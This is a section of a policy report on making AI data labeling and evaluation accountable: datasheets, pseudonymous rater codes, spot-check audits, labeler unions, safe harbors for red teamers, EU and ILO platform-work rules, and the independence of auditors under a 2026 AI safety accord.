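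Another objection is that when a thousand people share the credit, as they did for Humanity's Last Exam, nobody feels responsible for mistakes. *Credit and Recognition for Contributions to Data-Sharing Platforms* describes a solution that Rennie and colleagues proposed in the late 1990s. They wanted to replace authors with contributors, each responsible for their own part, and to add guarantors to oversee the whole project and double-check its integrity. An evaluation with 1,000 question writers could have one named guarantor for the answer key. That person would need the time and authority to correct it, or they would just be blamed for mistakes they couldn't fix.

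### Datasheets and reporting rules

Readers usually need to know how the work was done more than who did it. In 2018 Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed in *Datasheets for Datasets* that every dataset come with a document, like the data sheet for an electronic component, that answers standard questions about why the dataset was made, what it contains and how it was collected and labeled. The questions cover whether students, crowd workers or contractors collected the data, and how much they earned. Data statements, which Emily Bender and Batya Friedman proposed the same year for collections of text, also describe the labelers' backgrounds, including their native languages.

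In a 2021 study, Karen Boyd tested whether datasheets help. She gave 23 people a machine learning problem and a dataset with deliberate ethical problems, and 11 of them also received a datasheet. Those 11 mentioned ethical issues earlier and more often than the others. The comparison group makes this better evidence than most of these remedies have. But the groups were small, and Boyd measured whether people noticed problems, which doesn't guarantee that they would build a more reliable model.

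NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, asks researchers who use crowd workers to report the instructions and the pay. The *STREAM* standard asks for details of the people who took part in a human baseline. In principle, both address the lack of records on working conditions, but neither can make a company disclose who rated the data for a commercial model.

The Partnership on AI, a nonprofit whose members include AI companies, has published guidelines on how developers should treat data workers. It advises developers to pay at least a local living wage, pilot each task, choose suitable workers, check the instructions and give workers a regular way to communicate. A pilot could reveal that a time limit is too short before workers produce thousands of labels under it. With a regular channel, the Sama worker who asked OpenAI how to label an ambiguous story might have received an answer. DeepMind,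 now part of Google, worked with the nonprofit to put the guidelines into practice and published an account in 2022. However, the guidelines are voluntary, and companies that ignore them don't have to disclose it.

All these records can become a mere formality, as the individual slide limits for Pap smear screeners apparently did. For example, a developer could copy the same sentence about "trained annotators" into every datasheet.

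Spot checks are a cheap defense. Suppose 5% of a developer's labels have no record of which instructions the rater followed. An auditor who picks 60 labels at random and tries to trace each one will find at least one gap with probability

1 − 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 95%

The auditor needs to read only some of the records, and the developer can't know in advance which ones. This method checks whether records exist, but someone still has to compare a few of them with the workers' accounts.

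### Traceability under a pseudonym

A developer can trace a label without knowing the rater's name. One way to arrange it is as follows:

1. An independent registrar checks the rater's identity and qualifications, gives her a random code and stores the link between the code and her name separately.
2. Each label carries her code, the date, the version of the instructions, the time she had and the time she took.
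3. If a batch looks odd, the developer sends a question to the code, and the registrar forwards it to her.
4. Written rules limit when the registrar may reveal her name, for example if there is strong evidence of fraud.

Suppose 50 raters produce 100,000 labels, and one of them used outdated instructions for 3,000. Rater codes let the developer find and recheck those 3,000 labels instead of rechecking everything or accepting the mistakes. If several raters judge the same answers, the developer can also see whether one rater consistently gives higher safety scores than the others, much as Bessel compared astronomers. It can then use the code to contact that rater and ask for her reasons before deciding that she, rather than the others, is wrong.

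Codes don't guarantee anonymity. If only one rater is a virologist who speaks Swahili, those two facts identify her, so the developer should publish only totals for larger groups. A different code for each customer would make it harder for companies to combine their records about her. The registrar would also have to repeat identity checks occasionally, because people sell accounts.

A code can also help someone's career. *Transparency in authors' contributions and responsibilities to promote integrity in scientific publication* recommended pairing CRediT roles with ORCID, which gives researchers permanent identifiers, so that others could follow a researcher's contributions across papers. Similarly, a registrar could certify, without naming the customer, how many hours a rater had spent checking medical answers, say 700, and how often reviewers agreed with her. She could show the certificate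 to her next employer, which would weaken the pricing power that Matthew McMullen thought data companies gain from silence. No large AI developer seems to have described a system like this.

### Unions and safe harbors for testers

Recording faults does little good if the workers who notice them are afraid to report them. In May 2023, more than 150 people in Nairobi who had moderated content or labeled data for products including Facebook, TikTok and ChatGPT voted to form the African Content Moderators Union. Kenyan workers have since set up the Data Labelers Association. In the United States, raters who judged Google's search results for the contractor RaterLabs won a raise in early 2023, from as little as $10 an hour to at least $14, after a campaign with the Alphabet Workers Union.

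The raise shows that organized raters can get more money, but nobody published a comparison of their ratings before and after it. Unions may do more for the reliability of ratings by collecting complaints that individuals would not risk making. The Alphabet Workers Union helped run the 2025 survey in which many data workers said their time limits were too short for accurate work, a finding few employers would publish. Unions can also negotiate time limits, but organizing is difficult because many data workers are freelancers spread across several countries.

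Outside testers who attack a company's model without an invitation may lose their accounts or face a lawsuit, even if they only want to report a fault. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed two protections. Under a legal safe harbor, a company would promise not to sue people who test its models in good faith and follow its rules for reporting faults. A technical safe harbor would add a promise not to suspend their accounts for such testing. More than 350 people signed an open letter in support.

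Companies already make similar promises to people who look for ordinary security holes. Because a criminal could claim to be a researcher, Longpre and colleagues suggested that independent bodies, such as universities, could approve researchers in advance. The promises would not cover anyone who used an attack to cause harm. A safe harbor would let more people report faults, including in languages and subjects that a company's own testers neglect. It would not release contracted red teamers from their confidentiality agreements or help raters who spot a bad instruction.

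### Laws on platform work

The European Union's Platform Work Directive limits platforms' power over workers in the EU, whether they work online, deliver goods or drive taxis. Simet and Bacciarelli (2026), in *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection*, explain that if a platform controls someone's work, the law presumes that person is an employee unless the platform proves otherwise. The platform must tell workers how automated systems judge their performance, consult workers' representatives before changing those systems, and give workers a private channel to talk to one another. Only a human can decide to suspend or dismiss a worker.

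Those rights could make it safer to report a fault. Human Rights Watch surveyed platform workers in Texas, and nearly a third said an algorithm had shut them out at least once. Nearly half of these were later cleared, so roughly one in seven of the workers surveyed had lost access without doing anything wrong. Drivers in other countries told the organization they accepted unsafe rides because refusing might lower their ratings. A data rater with similar worries might judge a text she doesn't understand instead of skipping it.

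Member states had until December 2, 2026, to write the directive into national law. Simet and Bacciarelli found that only Italy, Slovakia and Estonia had done so by the day before, while eight countries, including Germany, had not published a draft. Stawiska's *Only four EU countries met the deadline* (2026) puts the final number at four. The fourth was apparently Lithuania, which Haász's *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre* (2026) lists with the other three. It is therefore too early for evidence of the directive's effect on working conditions, let alone on the quality of ratings. The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers' status with sweeping new directive* (2026) adds that platforms will have to declare work in the country where it is done. That should give governments a better idea of where Europe's data workers are, but the directive gives no rights to a labeler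 in Nairobi.

On June 12, 2026, the International Labour Organization (ILO), a United Nations agency, adopted a convention on platform work that could protect data workers. The Online Citizen's *ILO adopts landmark convention on decent work in the platform economy* (2026) describes it as the first global treaty to set binding labor standards for gig workers. Digital Watch's *ILO adopts Decent Work in the Platform Economy Convention 2026* includes data work among the jobs the convention covers.

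The ILO's *Convention concerning decent work in the platform economy* (2026) applies to online work and to chains of subcontractors. It allows workers to ask for a written explanation of an automated decision that harms their access to work, and for a review if a platform withholds pay or closes an account. They can also leave work without undue consequences if they reasonably believe it poses an "imminent and serious danger" to their health. A red teamer in severe distress might be able to use this right, though it isn't clear whether psychological harm would qualify.

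The convention has several gaps that matter for data workers. It defines a platform as one that uses automated decision-making, so a contractor whose managers assign every task by hand may fall outside it. It guarantees the minimum wage only to employees, and governments only have to consider extending it to the self-employed. Governments may also exclude limited categories of workers from the convention. None of its 33 articles gives workers the right to know who the customer is or what the work is for. Governments must also protect platforms' commercially sensitive information, and a platform could cite that protection to withhold these details.

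Privacy International's *What will the new Convention on Decent Work in the Platform Economy* welcomes the convention's rules on automated decisions but criticizes some of their wording as vague. The convention will take effect twelve months after two countries ratify it. It binds only the countries that ratify it (Eurofound, 2026). Kenya or the Philippines could therefore ratify it to protect its own data workers without waiting for the United States, but might worry that data companies would move elsewhere.

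### Outside auditors by December 31

Auditors could examine evidence that workers cannot publish. On September 29, 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI signed a voluntary accord with President Trump. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers. A company sets up controls to monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, and an internal team checks that these controls work. An outside auditor or evaluator then assesses them independently. An independent board committee receives reports from everyone involved and makes sure that the company fixes any problems.

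The companies agreed that by December 31, 2026, each would form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. Minimum internal standards for the controls are due by January 31, 2027, and each company will aim for its board committee to meet by then. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the pledges are voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors to finish. The accord creates no legal duties, though Trump called it morally binding.

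An auditor with enough access could inspect private records of who graded a test and under what conditions, and raters or red teamers could tell her in confidence about faults that managers had ignored. The published commitments don't require either. They cover controls on models, particularly for hacking and biological and chemical threats, and don't mention the people who produce labels or check answers. An auditor could confirm that a monitoring system runs as the company describes without learning that its graders had two minutes for each transcript.

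The auditors' independence is also in doubt, because the companies will choose them. Industrial Bio-Test was also an outside laboratory paid by its customers, and its reports were unreliable. An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat provides good evidence on how to reduce this conflict of interest. Factories there normally picked and paid their own pollution auditors, who often reported readings just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. In a study published in 2013, Esther Duflo and colleagues randomly assigned auditors to some factories, paid them from a common fund and had others recheck a sample of their readings. These auditors falsely reported compliance much less often, and the factories they inspected cut their pollution.

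The experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't show how much each one helped. But factories and regulators could identify the outside auditors in both groups, and many of the auditors the factories had chosen still reported false numbers. For the six AI companies, naming auditors in the next system card may matter less than who assigns and pays them and whether anyone rechecks their work.
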